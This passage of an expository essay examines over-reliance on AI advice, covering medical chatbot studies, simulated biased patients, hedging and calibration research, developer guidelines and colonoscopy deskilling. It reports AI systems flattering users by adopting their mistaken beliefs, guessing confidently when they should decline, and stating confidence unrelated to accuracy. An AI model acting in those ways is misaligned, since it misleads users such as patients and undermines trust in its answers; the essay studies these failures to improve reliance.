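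An even larger loss came afterwards. The share that included a relevant condition fell from about 69% of conversations to less than 34.5% of final answers. People often left out a relevant condition that the chatbot had suggested, but this may not simply be under-reliance, because choosing well was difficult. The chatbots suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and only 34% of these were right. Of the conditions that participants finally listed, 38.7% were right, so participants were only slightly better than the chatbots at separating good suggestions from bad.

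The models also made mistakes that had little to do with the user. Two people sent very similar descriptions of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a dangerous bleed around the brain. One received advice to seek emergency care, and the other received advice to lie down in a dark room. Someone who sees only the second answer cannot tell that it conflicts with the first.

The gap between the models and their users is smaller for the level of care, the decision that matters most to a patient, than for conditions. The models alone chose the right level 56.3% of the time on average, about 12 points more than the best group of users. Even a participant who received the models' advice intact and followed it would have chosen the wrong level in more than two cases out of five. The scoring for conditions also favored longer lists, because one match was enough, and participants named only 1.33 conditions on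 average.

These models date from 2024, and nobody seems to have published a repeat of the experiment with newer ones. Newer models still depend on what their users tell them. According to *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026), six leading models chose an acceptable level of urgency in 84.7% of free-text cases that included objective medical data, but in only 72.6% of those that described symptoms alone. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) reports that the chatbots recognised most emergencies from a single complete message, but cautions that this does not establish safety in conversations where the chatbot must work out what is missing.

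### Patients who already have a diagnosis in mind

A user can also mislead a chatbot without leaving anything out. Zuo, Wan and Wang (2026), in *Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations*, used one AI model to play patients in 1,273 cases from a medical exam. In one version, the patient described the case neutrally. In the other, the patient believed a wrong answer from the start and emphasised whatever seemed to support it, but still mentioned the contrary facts. After three rounds of conversation, the model being tested chose one of four answers.

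| Model | Accuracy with a neutral patient | Accuracy with a biased patient |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 64.0% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4o Mini | 69.5% | 47.5% |
| GPT-4o | 82.3% | 73.8% |
| o1-mini | 87.2% | 85.1% |

When the patient was biased, GPT-3.5 Turbo did no better than guessing, and 81% of its errors matched the patient's belief. If errors had fallen evenly among the three wrong answers, only a third would have matched. The model o1-mini, which reasons at length before it answers, was barely affected.

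The facts needed for a better diagnosis were often still in the conversation. o1-mini chose the right answer 63.7% of the time when Zuo and colleagues gave it the transcripts of GPT-3.5 Turbo's conversations with biased patients. GPT-3.5 Turbo, the weaker model, had apparently given the patient's opinion too much weight.

Real patients may affect a model's accuracy less than the simulated ones did, because the simulated patients never changed their minds and used medical terms that most people wouldn't know. When Bean and colleagues replaced their own participants with AI-simulated patients, the simulated patients scored higher and only weakly predicted which scenarios people would find difficult. The first simulation is therefore better evidence that a user's beliefs can change a model's accuracy than of how often this happens.

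It also shows a problem with measuring *e* and *r* separately. Suppose half of all users describe their symptoms neutrally. The chatbot gives them a wrong answer 10% of the time, and they follow half of those answers, so 5% of them follow a wrong answer. The other half have already settled on a wrong diagnosis. The chatbot is wrong for 30% of them, and they follow 90% of its wrong answers because they already agree, so 27% of them follow a wrong answer. The average across both groups is 16%, more than three times what a test with neutral users would predict. Some of these people would have made the same mistake without asking, in which case the chatbot failed to correct them but did not mislead them.

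### Payment and feedback

In their third experiment, Shaw and Nave tried to make people more careful. About half of the 450 participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer, and were told immediately whether each answer was right.

| | Accuracy without the chatbot | Chatbot right | Chatbot wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No payment or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% |
| Payment and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% |

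Among people who used the chat, those with payment and feedback rejected 42% of wrong answers, compared with 20% in the other group. They also followed slightly more of the right ones, so they relied on the chatbot more appropriately rather than just distrusting it more. But wrong advice still lowered accuracy by 19 points in the paid group, compared with 12 points in the unpaid group, because payment and feedback raised accuracy without the chatbot more than they raised accuracy with wrong advice. The figures without the chatbot come from a single puzzle per person, so the difference between the two drops is uncertain. Shaw and Nave always combined payment with feedback, so the experiment can't show which of them helped.

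Marcoccia and colleagues tested payment without feedback. In three experiments, some participants gained ten cents for a right answer, lost ten cents for a wrong one, and got nothing for declining to answer. To earn the most under this rule, participants should decline whenever they think they are more likely to be wrong than right. Payment made people consult the chatbot less often when they had the choice, and it raised accuracy among people with access to it by five to seven points. The share of questions they declined rose to between 2% and 8%, still far below the 21% to 41% among paid participants without the chatbot.

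In the fourth experiment, the screen showed a reminder of the payment rule with every question. Paid participants with the chatbot got 16% of questions right, declined to answer 8% and got 76% wrong, losing an average of six cents per question. Those without it got 27% right and declined to answer 41%, losing an average of about half a cent per question.

Outside the laboratory, people often have much stronger reasons to be careful, as a person with chest pain has far more at stake than ten cents. *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming* suggests that participants may agree with an AI more readily because their mistakes have no consequences. But motivation helps most when people are able to check the AI's answer. Thinking harder can help with the puzzles because they contain everything needed to solve them, but it can't help anyone work out the colour of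 a cartoon turtle. A patient may likewise be unable to judge a diagnosis, however much it matters to them.

Immediate feedback is also hard to provide. Most headaches go away whatever advice a person followed, so recovery is weak evidence that the advice was good. A chatbot company could let people practise on questions with known answers, including some that its model gets wrong. These experiments didn't test whether the lessons would carry over to users' own questions. Each experiment lasted one session, so they also can't show how weeks of use would affect people's own skills.

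### Answering before seeing the AI's answer

Another option is to change the interface so that people think before they see the advice. An early test, *To Trust or to Think* (2021), asked people to identify the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in a photograph of a meal and choose a replacement. The analysis covered 199 people, and the advice came from a simulated AI that was right 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others had to answer first, click a button to see the suggestion, or wait 30 seconds for it.

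When the AI had picked the wrong ingredient, people followed its suggestion 64% of the time if they saw it immediately, and 48% of the time on average with the three designs that delayed it. These three designs did not differ significantly from one another, so the experiment does not show that answering first works better than waiting. On the questions the AI got wrong, people without AI answered 49% correctly, compared with 27% for people given delayed advice and 8% for people given immediate advice.

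Overall accuracy barely changed, at 57% with delayed advice and 56% with immediate advice. The AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions, so a 19-point gain on those should have raised overall accuracy by nearly five points. It rose by only one, which implies that people with delayed advice did about five points worse when the AI was right. The delay reduced over-reliance but apparently increased under-reliance, which cancelled most of the benefit.

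Later results are mixed. *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice* describes an experiment in which trainee teachers who decided first were less likely to copy a misleading recommendation. They benefited mainly when the AI was wrong. In *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, delaying the advice did not significantly improve overall performance. People who had to request advice followed it more often than those who saw it automatically, whether it was right or wrong, probably because they asked when they were unsure. Chatbot users also choose to ask, which is a reason to doubt that a request button or a delay would protect them much. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of 373 people judging the risk of violence by psychiatric patients, in which three designs of this kind failed to reduce bias from the AI's recommendations.

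Answering first is most useful to someone who knows enough to form a reasonable first answer. But with a chatbot, a patient who commits to a wrong diagnosis and types it into the chat may get a less accurate reply, as in the simulation by Zuo and colleagues. The meal experiment did not have this risk. An app could avoid it by recording the user's first answer without passing it to the model, and asking for symptoms separately.

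People without the knowledge to judge an answer may benefit more from evidence they can check. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), participants checked AI-generated answers against a full document, selected passages from it, or another AI's explanation of whether the answer was supported. They worked faster with the passages than with the full document, and about as well. They were also quick with the AI explanations, but they relied on them too much and became less accurate. This fits five earlier experiments that *AI Watchdog* cites, in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem. A passage from a trusted health website can make a general claim about a disease easy to check, but the patient still has to decide whether the claim applies to their own case.

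## What an assistant's own answers can do

Most of the controls described so far rely on users doing something extra, such as opening a source or answering first. Developers can also change how the assistant answers. In the formula *e* × *r*, an assistant lowers *e* by declining to answer when its evidence is weak. It could also lower *r* by showing which of its answers are doubtful, provided that people become more careful with the wrong answers and keep using the right ones. By late 2026 some models had become good at declining. Warnings about individual answers work less well, because the uncertainty models express is only loosely related to their mistakes.

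### Why language models guess

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) traces invented answers to both stages of a model's training. In the first stage, the model learns to imitate a huge body of text. Spelling follows patterns, so the model learns it easily, but nothing about a person's name reveals their birthday. If 20% of the birthdays in the text appear only once, Kalai and colleagues expect the model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong after this stage. They asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's own birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all wrong.

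In the second stage, developers train the model to be more useful and to make fewer such errors. Kalai and colleagues, three of whom worked at OpenAI, argue that models still guess after this stage because the tests used to compare them reward guessing. Nine of the ten popular tests they examined gave no credit for "I don't know".

Suppose two models can each answer 60 out of 100 questions correctly and have a 25% chance of guessing correctly on each of the other 40. One declines to answer those 40 and scores 60. The other guesses, gets ten right, and scores 70. The second model ranks higher on a league table, although it gave 30 wrong answers.

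Kalai and colleagues propose that test instructions state how confident a model should be before it answers. If that threshold is *t*, a right answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns nothing, and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points. At a threshold of 75%, a wrong answer loses three points. If a model has probability *p* of being right, answering earns an average of *p* − 3(1 − *p*) points, which is positive only if *p* is more than 75%. The cautious model in the example still scores 60, but the one that guesses falls to 70 − 90 = −20.

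This explains why a developer who wants high scores would end up with a model that guesses, but it doesn't measure how much of the guessing comes from the tests rather than other parts of training. Kalai and colleagues reject the idea that every language model must hallucinate. A program that answered a fixed list of questions from a database and otherwise replied "I don't know" would never hallucinate, though few people would want such a limited adviser.

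### Wrong answers and refusals in late 2026

*AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, penalises guessing in much this way. Its factual questions cover fields such as law, health and software engineering. A model's net score is the percentage of questions it gets right minus the percentage it gets wrong, so declining to answer does not lower the score. The other figures in the table are calculated from the scores Artificial Analysis published, and are rounded.

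| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 (Anthropic) | 68% | 22% | 10% | 46 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (Google) | 59% | 5% | 37% | 54 |

Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy of any model on the test, while Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest net score. They resemble the two models in the example. Of the answers that are clearly right or wrong, about 24% of Fable 5.1's are wrong, compared with 7% of Carbon's. Carbon is the better adviser if a wrong answer does more than about half as much harm as a right answer does good. A wrong answer surely does that much harm to a lawyer checking a precedent, but perhaps not to someone who wants ideas to look into and will check them all.

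These error rates are higher than most users will experience, because Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not get right, not the chance that an answer is wrong. That rate is about 69% for Fable 5.1 and 11% for Carbon. The lowest is 4%, for Gemini 4 Argon.

Developers' own figures can also be unstable. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra first listed a hallucination rate of 4.2%, then 2% a few hours later. The figure for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, fell from 12.2% to 9.4% at the same time. OpenAI said it had made fixes so that the numbers would be its best estimate of the models' performance.

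Sometimes an assistant should ask a question instead of guessing. *Wrong with Confidence* (Sadi, Tasin and colleagues, 2026) tested five models that anyone can download on 142 factual questions, asking each once in full and once with a key detail missing. For example, "Of which tribe of Red Indians was Geronimo a chief?" became "Of which tribe was this chief?" Given the incomplete questions, the models asked for the missing detail or declined to answer only 34% of the time. When they did answer these, they were wrong 52% of the time, compared with 39% for the full questions.

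Some of the incomplete questions still contained strong hints, so answering them was sometimes reasonable. The researchers also switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning or set it as low as possible, which may have made the models less likely to detect that something was missing. Still, Bean and colleagues found that people who describe an illness to a chatbot often leave out symptoms, and an assistant that guesses at the missing information can give them a wrong answer.

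### Right once or right every time

An assistant can also answer one question correctly and get a nearly identical one wrong. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four, each with an original question and three variations on it (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*).

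On a single try, the five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly. When Kelly and colleagues required a model to be right consistently, across repeated tries and all the variations in a family, the average for those five fell to 85.8%. The best, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 92.4%.

Single-try accuracy is the right estimate of *e* for someone who asks only one question. But most people use an assistant repeatedly and may check less after a run of right answers, like the lawyers whose earlier citations had turned out to be correct. Consistent accuracy shows how far a right answer to one question justifies trust in the answer to a similar one, such as when a chatbot has read one medicine label correctly and the user shows it another.

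Given several attempts, the same five models succeeded on every family, so most of their failures came from inconsistency rather than a complete inability to do the task. Users can easily check for this by asking again in different words. If the answers conflict, at least one is wrong. Agreement is weaker evidence, because a model can repeat the same mistake.

The exam exaggerates how often the models fail at everyday tasks, because Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five models from the first half of 2026 had got it wrong in four tries. Of the wrong answers, 73% involved seeing something in an image, and extra reasoning helped much less on image tasks than on text. Models made significant progress on these questions in six months, according to Google's *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon*.

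### Confidence that matches accuracy

An assistant that can't always be right could at least indicate when it is likely to be wrong. Calibration is how closely an assistant's stated confidence matches how often it is right. Kalai and colleagues compare it to weather forecasting. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain, it rains about 70% of the time.

Suppose an assistant gives 100 answers, 50 with 90% confidence and 50 with 60% confidence. It is well calibrated if 45 of the first group and 30 of the second are right. A user with time to check only half the answers should check the less confident ones, which contain 20 of the 25 errors.

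Now suppose the assistant gives all 100 answers a confidence of 75%. It is still perfectly calibrated, because 75 are right, but the user can't tell which to check. If she picks 50 at random, she will find only 12 or 13 of the 25 errors on average. To be helpful, an assistant therefore has to be calibrated and also have lower confidence in the answers that are wrong.

Kalai and colleagues note that models are often well calibrated after the first stage of training but may not be after the second. When asked how sure they are, models tend to report high confidence whatever the quality of the answer. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) cites research in which models' stated confidence averaged 94%, regardless of how good their explanations were.

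Most users never ask for a number and see only the wording of the answer. Sadi and colleagues therefore counted how often the five models hedged unprompted, with phrases such as "I think" or "might". They found no hedge in 75% of the wrong answers. Hedged answers were wrong 64% of the time, compared with 40% for unhedged answers.

A hedge is therefore only a weak sign that an answer is wrong. A user who ignored every hedged answer would avoid about a quarter of the wrong answers and lose about a ninth of the right ones. Of the answers she kept, 40% would still be wrong, only slightly better than the 44% for all answers. The models hedged 27% of their mistakes when a key detail was missing from the question, only slightly more than the 22% they hedged when the question was complete.

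### How people respond to the wording

People react strongly to an assistant's choice of words. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports how often people relied on answers with different openings.

| Opening words | People who relied on the answer |
|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I would answer it's" | 68% |
| "I'm fairly sure it's" | 68% |
| "I'm pretty confident it's" | 84% |
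| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

Every figure is a multiple of four, which suggests about 25 ratings for each phrase, so small differences may be due to chance. The gap between the top and bottom of the table is far too large to be explained that way. People relied on "I would answer it's" about two-thirds of the time, even though it expresses no particular confidence. People therefore tend to rely on answers without a hedge, and most of the wrong answers that Sadi and colleagues collected had no hedge.

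Hedges should reduce reliance on wrong answers more than on right ones, since a warning that makes people reject everything is no improvement. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) cites an earlier experiment in which starting answers with "I'm not sure, but" reduced reliance when the model was wrong. An impersonal statement that there was uncertainty worked less well.

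In *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026) separated the effect of hedging from the effect of hedging the right answers. They showed 210 people in Britain recordings of a puzzle in which a person describes a piece and an AI based on GPT-4.1 selects and places it. The person describing the piece normally can't see what the AI has done. Participants decided whether to accept each move or respond in another way, such as undoing it or asking the AI to check.

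| What people saw | Right moves accepted | Wrong moves accepted |
|---|---|---|
| The AI's original message | 79% | 78% |
| The message and a precise description of the piece | 79% | 57% |
| The description, with hedges on about half of the wrong moves | 74% | 36% |
| The description, with hedges wherever the AI's own uncertainty was high | 60% | 50% |
| The original message and a view of the board | 65% | 30% |

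With only the original message, people accepted wrong moves as readily as right ones. A precise description cut acceptance of wrong moves by 21 percentage points without reducing acceptance of right ones, because people could compare it with the piece they had asked for. Adding well-placed hedges cut acceptance of wrong moves by another 21 points, but also cut acceptance of right moves by about five points.

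The researchers could place hedges that well only because they knew which moves were wrong, which a developer would not. When they based the hedges on the AI's own uncertainty, acceptance fell by seven percentage points for wrong moves and by more than 18 for right ones. If accepting a wrong move were as bad as rejecting a right one, these hedges would be worth adding only if nearly three-quarters of the moves were wrong. The threshold for hedges placed with knowledge of the wrong moves would be about a fifth.

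This comparison makes hedging look slightly worse than it is. People who did not accept a right move could ask the AI to check it, which takes time but doesn't ruin the puzzle. The moves chosen for the experiment were also unusually difficult. The AI's stated confidence distinguished right from wrong with an AUC of 0.65 over all the recorded moves, but did no better than chance on the moves people judged.

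The stated uncertainty of the newer models that Poelitz and colleagues tested, GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, was also only a weak sign of their errors in this task. Vague instructions made all three models more uncertain, as they should. But adding pieces that looked like the right one raised the error rate from 19% to 50% and barely changed the models' stated uncertainty. The models were often almost as confident when they chose a look-alike as when they chose the correct piece. They also rarely asked for clarification. GPT-5 did so after 17% of instructions and GPT-5.5 after 6%. Doctors and lawyers also have to distinguish between similar things, such as diseases with similar symptoms or cases with similar facts. A model that behaved the same way there would give users little warning in the situations where they most needed it.

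More detail about uncertainty doesn't necessarily help. Villavicencio and colleagues asked 192 people eight difficult medical questions and gave them prepared answers from GPT-4o mini, half of them wrong. One group saw no uncertainty information. The other groups saw either a single score for the whole answer, a score for each step of the reasoning, or red shading on the words where the model's uncertainty was highest.

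Shading the doubtful words made people agree with the AI more often. The researchers did not establish why, but an answer with a few shaded words may give the impression that someone has checked the rest. Scores for each step made people less likely to search the internet or open the links provided, so people partly replaced outside evidence with the AI's own uncertainty estimates. None of the designs reliably made people more accurate. Each design used a different method to estimate uncertainty, so the differences between them may not come only from the level of detail. The researchers also did not select answers with accurate uncertainty scores, so the study tested the warnings available now, and better ones might help more.

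The length of an answer can also mislead people about its accuracy. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) cites research in which people overestimated how accurate models were, and longer explanations made them more confident whether or not the answer was right. In the tests by Sadi and colleagues, models gave answers about 45% longer to medical questions when the user mentioned being a patient, a doctor or a researcher. Users who mention such a role may therefore find an answer more convincing just because it is longer.

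### When a warning is worth giving

Some people object to hedging because users soon ignore constant warnings, and because even a good adviser becomes tiresome and less useful by always expressing doubt. Both objections are right when every answer has the same warning, such as a line at the bottom of the screen saying that AI can make mistakes.

The solution is to vary the warning with the case, as the traffic lights for Pakistani doctors were meant to do. But this gets harder as assistants improve. Suppose an assistant gives 1,000 answers, 950 right and 50 wrong, and puts a warning on 80% of the wrong ones and 10% of the right ones. Of its 135 warnings, 40 (30%) are justified. If a better model gets 990 right and warns at the same rates, only eight of its 107 warnings (7%) are justified, and users would have good reason to ignore them. To keep 30% of its warnings justified, the better model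 would have to cut false warnings from 10% of its right answers to about 2%.

An assistant should also consider the stakes when deciding whether to warn about a possible error. A 2% chance of error in a drug dose deserves a warning, while a 20% chance in a film recommendation probably doesn't. An assistant that hedges according to uncertainty alone would warn about the film but not the drug.

It also helps for the assistant to say exactly what it is unsure about. "I'm not sure about the dose for children, so check the leaflet" lets the user rely on the rest of the answer and points them to a source other than the model. This is closer to the precise descriptions in the puzzle experiment, which helped people reject wrong moves without making them reject right ones.

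### Agreement that adds no evidence

Calibration assumes the assistant's answer depends on the evidence. A sycophantic assistant's answer depends partly on the user's opinion, so its agreement is weak evidence that the user is right, even though it feels like confirmation.

Suppose a woman is 70% sure that the answer to a yes-or-no medical question is yes, and that this is an accurate reflection of what she knows. She consults an independent adviser who is right 80% of the time. If the adviser agrees, the chance that she is right rises to:

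(0.7 × 0.8) / (0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2) = 90%

If the adviser repeats whatever she believes, it will agree whether she is right or wrong, so her chance of being right stays at 70%. But if she thinks the adviser is independent, she will now feel 90% sure. This is the most extreme form of correlation neglect, because all of the adviser's evidence is her own.

Real assistants are more likely to be partly sycophantic. If an assistant repeats the user's opinion half of the time and judges independently the other half, its agreement raises the chance that she is right to 78%. Its disagreement lowers the chance to 37%, just as an independent adviser's would. But it disagrees half as often, so she misses half of the corrections that an independent adviser would have given her. She can't see this loss, since nothing on the screen shows that the assistant would have disagreed with someone else.

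In the experiment with simulated patients described earlier, a patient's mistaken belief made a weaker model much less accurate but barely affected a stronger one. No real patients took part, so the experiment could not measure how a model's agreement would affect a person's confidence.

Developers can test for sycophancy by asking a model the same question twice, once neutrally and once with the user's opinion attached. If the opinion contains no new facts, the answer should be the same. Users can do something similar by leaving out their opinion or asking for the best case against it. Hedging would not solve the problem, because a sycophantic assistant could also adjust its confidence to please the user.

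### What developers ask of their models

Anthropic and OpenAI both publish rules for how their models should behave. In its January 2026 constitution for Claude, Anthropic asks the model to be calibrated and open about its confidence, and not to flatter people or try to make them rely on it. Anthropic accepts reliance that a person would endorse on reflection. For example, someone who asks for code may not want to learn programming, while someone who does would be better served by an explanation. Anthropic also compares healthy reliance on AI to trust in a good doctor or an encyclopedia, which is reasonable as long as the source is reliable and people's trust depends on that reliability. This is close to what researchers call appropriate reliance.

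In the 2025 versions of its Model Spec, OpenAI ranked the possible outcomes of a question from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer, and a confident wrong answer. It also asked that factual answers stay the same however the user phrases the question, which rules out sycophancy about facts. On dependence, OpenAI mainly addressed emotional reliance, and asked the model to support people's relationships with others.

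OpenAI's ranking places giving no answer above giving a wrong one, whereas most tests count only right answers and so score both as zero. A developer that adopted the ranking but trained a model to do well on such tests would be working against its own ranking. The ranking also doesn't specify how much worse each result is than the one before, so it can't be used to determine how confident a model should be before it answers, which is a number that Kalai and colleagues' penalty requires.

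These documents describe the companies' aims, so measurements are needed to show how their models behave. Sadi and colleagues tested five models, including gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI released for anyone to download. It answered 68% of the questions that lacked a key detail, and 80% of its wrong answers had no hedge. Most of its mistakes were therefore close to the worst result in OpenAI's ranking, although they were usually stated plainly rather than emphatically, and the model was running at its lowest reasoning setting. Claude Fable 5.1 gave wrong answers to about 22% of the questions in the Artificial Analysis test when it could have declined without penalty. That falls short of ideal behaviour, but the published scores don't show whether it expressed doubt in those answers, so they can't show how well it meets Anthropic's aim of calibration.

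Developers could make such comparisons easier by publishing three rates that a single accuracy figure doesn't show: how often each new model declines to answer, how often it hedges on wrong answers and on right ones, and how often a user's opinion changes its answer.

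## Colonoscopy and the loss of unaided skill

Clear answers and well-placed warnings help only if the person reading them can still recognise a mistake. The worked example at the start treated that ability as fixed, but it may decline in people who work with AI for months, which is called deskilling. *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) reports that 77% of the doctors in an American survey were worried about it. Some of the most direct evidence comes from colonoscopy, where researchers have measured how well doctors perform on days when the AI is off.

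### How the AI marks polyps

In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a flexible tube with a camera through the large bowel and examines the lining while slowly withdrawing the tube. The doctor looks mainly for adenomas, a type of polyp that is benign but can turn into cancer, and can usually remove them during the procedure. Computer-aided detection analyses the live video, draws a box around anything that looks like a polyp, and sometimes plays a sound. The doctor then decides whether it is a polyp and whether to remove it. The software doesn't steer the camera, so it can't mark a polyp that the doctor never brings into view.

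Hospitals judge colonoscopies by the adenoma detection rate, the share in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Doctors with higher rates prevent more cancer. Sánchez cites a randomised trial of 685 patients in which AI raised the rate from 40.4% to 54.8%. AI also gives many false alarms. Half of the 124 doctors surveyed in a network of American veterans' hospitals complained of too many, according to AGA's *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds*.

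### The Polish study

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 19 doctors at four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021. Each doctor had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Because of a separate trial, the AI was on some days and off others, so the researchers could compare unaided colonoscopies from the three months before its introduction with those from the three months after. They left out the first 100 colonoscopies at each centre after the introduction, when doctors were still getting used to the system.

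| | Colonoscopies | With an adenoma found | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 795 | 226 | 28.4% |
| After, AI off | 648 | 145 | 22.4% |
| After, AI on | 734 | 186 | 25.3% |

Unaided detection fell by 6.0 percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Detection with the AI on was also about three points below the old unaided rate, though that difference could be due to chance. Across both kinds of procedure, doctors found adenomas in 24.0% of patients after the AI was introduced. If the AI caused the whole fall, introducing it lowered the overall detection rate at these centres.

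Budzyń and colleagues point out that deskilling could make AI look better than it is in randomised trials. Doctors in those trials often use AI for some patients and not for others, so deskilling could lower the results of the comparison group. In the Polish figures, the AI seems to add three points compared with unaided work in the same months, but to subtract three compared with the months before.

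### Other explanations for the fall

A before-and-after study can't separate the AI's effect from that of anything else that changed at the same time. The number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 to 1,382, and Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London suggests in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths* that busier or more tired doctors may have missed more. But Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, and the centres used the free capacity for patients on their waiting lists. Because the study counted only diagnostic colonoscopies, the doctors' total workload may have grown much less than its figures did. Results from Montreal also make tiredness a less convincing explanation. *Computer-aided colonoscopy alert fatigue and its effect on adenoma detection* reports that unaided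 detection there was as high late in a doctor's day as early (41% and 39%), while detection with AI dropped from 50% to 40%.

The change in patients is harder to rule out as a cause. The later group was slightly younger, which should lower detection, and included more men, which should raise it. After adjustment for age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower. But the reason for the colonoscopy was missing for 37% of patients, and people from a waiting list may have been at lower risk in unrecorded ways. Johan Hulleman, who studies reliance on AI at Manchester University, told Michigan Public (2025) that variation among patients might explain part of the drop. He also doubted that three months was long enough for anyone to lose a skill that took 26 years to build.

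Three months might be long enough to change a habit, though. Budzyń and colleagues think the doctors became less motivated and less focused without the AI, and cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less during colonoscopy when they had it. In a letter about the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) suggest that doctors may instead have moved their attention to other parts of the job, such as exposing more of the bowel lining. The Polish data don't include how long doctors spent withdrawing the camera, so they can't show which explanation is right. Data from similar centres without AI over the same months would have been even more useful, because they would have shown whether detection fell there too.

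### Contrary results from Norway and Japan

In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through a total of 5,013 colonoscopies, performed before the doctors had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The study's outcome was the share of procedures in which a doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

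| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group was measurably worse after the AI was removed. For experienced doctors, the odds of finding such a polyp were 7% lower than before, with a margin of error from 24% lower to 12% higher, which excludes a fall as large as the Polish one. The part of their gain that the inexperienced doctors appear to have kept mostly reflects a change in who did the procedures. Three of them, all with below-average rates at the start, did very few in the last phase, and the gain almost disappears once the analysis allows for differences between doctors.

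The two studies may both be right. Pedersen and colleagues note that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped, so the effect may fade once doctors stop using AI. Doctors who rely on AI may also be missing mainly the small growths that matter least. The Norwegian measure excludes polyps under 5 mm, and in Poland the number of advanced adenomas found, the ones most likely to become cancer, did not change, although they were too rare for the study to rule out a sizeable fall.

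A Japanese study fits the idea of a fading effect less well. Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, followed doctors at one hospital for three years with AI in half of the examination rooms. These doctors also switched between aided and unaided work, yet their unaided detection did not decline, and those who were good at the start kept improving. Over three years, doctors could have improved for other reasons, which could hide a loss of skill. An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, adds that the research team included developers of the software.

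Deskilling in colonoscopy is therefore a reasonable suspicion based on one study that others have not reproduced. The Polish researchers, replying to letters about their paper, said it was meant to generate hypotheses.

### Judging news with a chatbot

In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, Rani, Danry and colleagues at MIT's Media Lab (2025) looked for a similar effect in members of the public. They ran three online sessions over four weeks with 67 people. In each session, participants judged whether four news items, each a headline with a picture, were real or fake. They then discussed the items with a chatbot based on GPT-4o, which tried to persuade them of the right answer, and judged the items again. Finally, they judged new items alone.

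Talking to the chatbot raised accuracy by 21 percentage points on average. But on the new items, accuracy was 15.3 points lower in the last session than in the first, almost entirely because people accepted more of the fakes. Both scores come from immediately after people had used the chatbot, although MIT News' *The consequences of relying on AI for accurate news* describes the drop as a decline from before the study started. Scores from the beginning of each session are a better guide to lasting ability. Those fell by 6.8 points, with a margin of error from a 15.3-point drop to a 1.7-point rise.

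The study shows that a month of corrections did not teach people to spot fakes. It is much weaker evidence that they got worse, because nobody did the same sessions without the chatbot, and boredom could also have lowered the later scores. People may also misjudge how their own skill changed. Over the month, 18 of the 67 participants became more convinced that the chatbot was teaching them.

Danry told MIT News that AIs that "tell" are more likely to foster reliance, while those that "ask" help people learn. But everyone in the experiment used the same chatbot, so it did not compare one kind with the other. Instead, the researchers had a language model label what the chatbot did in each conversation. When it asked guiding questions, people tended to do slightly worse on fake items during the conversation (a correlation of −0.18) and better on new ones afterwards (0.29). The second correlation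 is barely statistically significant, and the researchers examined many strategies. Asking people how confident they were was associated with much worse results afterwards (−0.42).

Cause and effect may also run the other way. The chatbot received each person's first answer and instructions to persuade those who were wrong and reinforce those who were right, so people who were already good at spotting fakes had different conversations. Guiding questions correlated most strongly (0.46) with people's accuracy before the chatbot had said anything. Randomly assigning people to a chatbot that makes statements or one that asks questions would be a fair test of Danry's claim.

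### What a weaker check costs

Deskilling matters for over-reliance because the share of wrong outputs that people follow, *r*, depends on what they can do unaided. Suppose 1,000 polyps appear on camera. The AI marks 900, and the doctor recognises them all. She also finds 70% of the 100 unmarked polyps, the same share she would find without AI. If her unaided skill then falls by about a fifth, as the detection rate did in Poland, she finds 55% of the unmarked polyps.

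| Polyps missed out of 1,000 | Unaided skill 70% | Unaided skill 55% |
|---|---|---|
| AI on | 30 | 45 |
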